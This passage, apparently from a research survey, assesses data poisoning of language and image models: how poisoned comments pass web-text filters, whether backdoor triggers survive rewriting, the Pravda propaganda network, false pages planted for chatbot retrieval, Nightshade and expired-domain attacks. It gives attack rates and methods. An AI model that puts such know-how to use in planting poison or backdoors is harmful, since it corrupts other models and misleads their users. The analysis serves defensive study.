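| Captured | Replaced comments on saved copies of the pages with poison, then extracted the plain text | 71.9% |
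| Not filtered | Ran the extracted pages through the filters used for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |

The product is about 0.13%, or one crawled page in 750, which is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. For pages with a comment section, the chance is about 4%. Most of the loss comes from filters applied to whole pages, and pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%. The filters were designed to remove low-quality text and don't seem to detect poison specifically.

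At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues take the number 250 from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. The documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, but the simulated comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 comments might have much less effect.

The estimate of 0.13% is also uncertain. The researchers tested only one set of filters, and because they posted nothing on live websites, they did not measure how many comments moderators and spam protection would stop. An attacker who bought advertisements instead of posting comments would probably get nothing into the training text. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because Common Crawl doesn't run the scripts that load advertisements.

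Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the claim that one company is better than another survived in 65% of documents, but a trigger phrase survived in only 7%. Rewriting is more likely to remove a backdoor trigger, which depends on exact wording, than a claim about a company, which can be expressed in different words.

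Graf and colleagues argue that developers who publish their data sources and filters are more exposed to poisoning, because attackers can study them. They also expect languages with little text on the web to be more exposed, since the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of their text. They measured neither effect, and their pipeline removes pages that aren't in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives some support for the second point, finding that articles from state-controlled media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur data in public collections of web text. One kind of publisher can therefore supply a large share of the training data for a language with little web text, although publishing state media is not in itself data poisoning.

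### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-documented suspected attempt to influence language models through the open web. Its many websites copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. They promote particular claims on selected topics, especially the war in Ukraine, so if the network is meant to poison training data, it is a subpopulation attack.

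The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from two days of articles on ten of the network's 97 sites, and half of those articles came from one site. It is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

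The sites are hard for people to use (they have no search function and scroll badly, for instance), so the Project thinks the operators may have built the network for language models. It also considered other motives, such as saturating the web or making claims seem familiar through repetition. Evidence of intent is more direct for another organization, the Social Design Agency, which the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. In *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, the Ukrainian outlet Главком describes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents. According to the documents, the agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany and monthly edits meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents are not evidence that the plan affected any model.

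The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data, held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network's claims may also enter training data through Wikipedia. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

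Developers filter Common Crawl before training, so a page in the archive may still never reach a model. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned Pravda's articles, because most of them appeared after the knowledge cutoff of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B. It tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

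Other campaigns were less successful. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, mostly loaded their articles with scripts that Common Crawl does not run, so it archived those pages without the article text. Some Glassbridge press releases loaded without these scripts, and the model reproduced one almost exactly.

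DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. A model's ability to continue the RT article from its first sentence is good evidence that it memorized that piece of propaganda, but not that it would repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a warning, but that result may not apply to a subject as widely covered as the war.

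Once investigators have exposed a campaign, developers can filter out its material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers took steps to address Russian state propaganda in their training data, and they believe they were the first to do so. A blocklist will miss some of this material, because the network keeps adding domains and takes its content from sources that remain online.

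### False pages that a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots search the web when answering a question and rely partly on what they find. A false page can therefore influence an answer as soon as the search finds it, even if the model's training data contain nothing false on the subject. The attacker needs much less lead time than for poisoning training data, and can correct a bad guess by publishing another page. The developer can also respond quickly by blocking the site. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, later fine-tuning weakened the preferences planted in a model, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can remove poison is probably too pessimistic.

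People sometimes cite chatbot tests as evidence of poisoned training data when retrieval explains the results better. In the best-known test, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of 450 answers and debunked them in 48%. In 56 answers, they linked directly to Pravda articles that contained false claims. One chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, and the audit came out on 6 March, too soon for the article to have gone through a normal pretraining run. NewsGuard writes that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data".

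The 34% figure also depends on how NewsGuard worded its prompts. It wrote a third of them as if the claim were true, and another third to imitate a user who wanted to produce misinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, found much lower rates. The audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified.

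Almost all of these citations came in answers to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else, a situation known as a data void. They argue that if the network had successfully poisoned the training data, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. But poisoned training data should also have the most effect on subjects that rarely appear in unpoisoned text, which weakens this argument. The links and recent dates are better evidence that the chatbots found the sites through search than the narrowness of the questions is.

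Retrieval remains a problem in more recent tests. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarizes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos highlights false material on websites that seem reliable, which chatbots find when they search. The rates in the three studies are not comparable because each used different claims and prompts.

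Planting a false page for a chatbot to retrieve would also suit the bidder better than poisoning the chatbot's training data. The bidder could wait to learn who its rival was before publishing a false page about that firm, as long as the customer asked the chatbot about the rival and the chatbot's search found the page before the customer decided.

### Protest poisoning and Nightshade

Some people poison data to make AI models worse in general. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a protest project launched in January 2026 that tries to sabotage technology companies' models by getting their crawlers to collect poisoned data. The project says on its website that machine intelligence threatens the human species. According to an unnamed source, its members work for major American AI companies.

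This is untargeted poisoning, so the protesters don't need to foresee what anyone will ask. But judging by Halder and colleagues' experiments, they need a lot of poison. They also need publicity to recruit people to spread it, and developers can learn from that publicity what to look for. No one seems to have published a measurement of the project's effect on any model, deployed or experimental.

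Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Nightshade, a tool with a narrower aim, for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work without permission. It makes small pixel changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns a wrong association for one concept. For example, the model might draw a cat when asked for a dog. The artist chooses the concept before training but doesn't have to guess the exact prompt.

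Shan and colleagues reported that their Nightshade attack could corrupt a concept in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with fewer than 100 altered pictures. Even a huge training set may contain few pictures of a given concept, so the poison competes with only a small part of the data. The damage spread to related concepts, and attacks on many concepts at once made the model worse in general. If enough artists each chose their own concept, their separate attacks could add up to something like untargeted poisoning. But these results come from the researchers' own training runs, and no company appears to have confirmed that Nightshade damaged an image generator it had released.

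### Attacks on one particular input

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone poisoned a deployed model's training data to make it fail on one particular input. Carlini and colleagues conducted the most systematic search, looking for signs of the expired-domain attack in two data sets. They checked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the first data set, one domain with more than ten pictures met both conditions, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand of them, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

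This search could find a targeted attack as easily as an untargeted one because it looked for the poisoned data itself, not its effects on a model. But it covered only one method of attack, and in LAION-400M it checked only a small sample of the domains.

Other evidence comes mostly from campaigns that are easy to see. Investigators can count the Pravda network's articles and ask chatbots about its claims, and protesters announce what they are doing. Someone who poisons a model to make it fail on one input has good reason to hide it. The attack is also hard to notice, because overall accuracy stays the same and even the victim sees only one wrong answer, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

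The absence of reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of 50 had would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. A better reason to expect few of them is that they require a lot of planning, and an attacker can often get the same wrong answer more easily by altering the input or publishing a false page for a chatbot to find.
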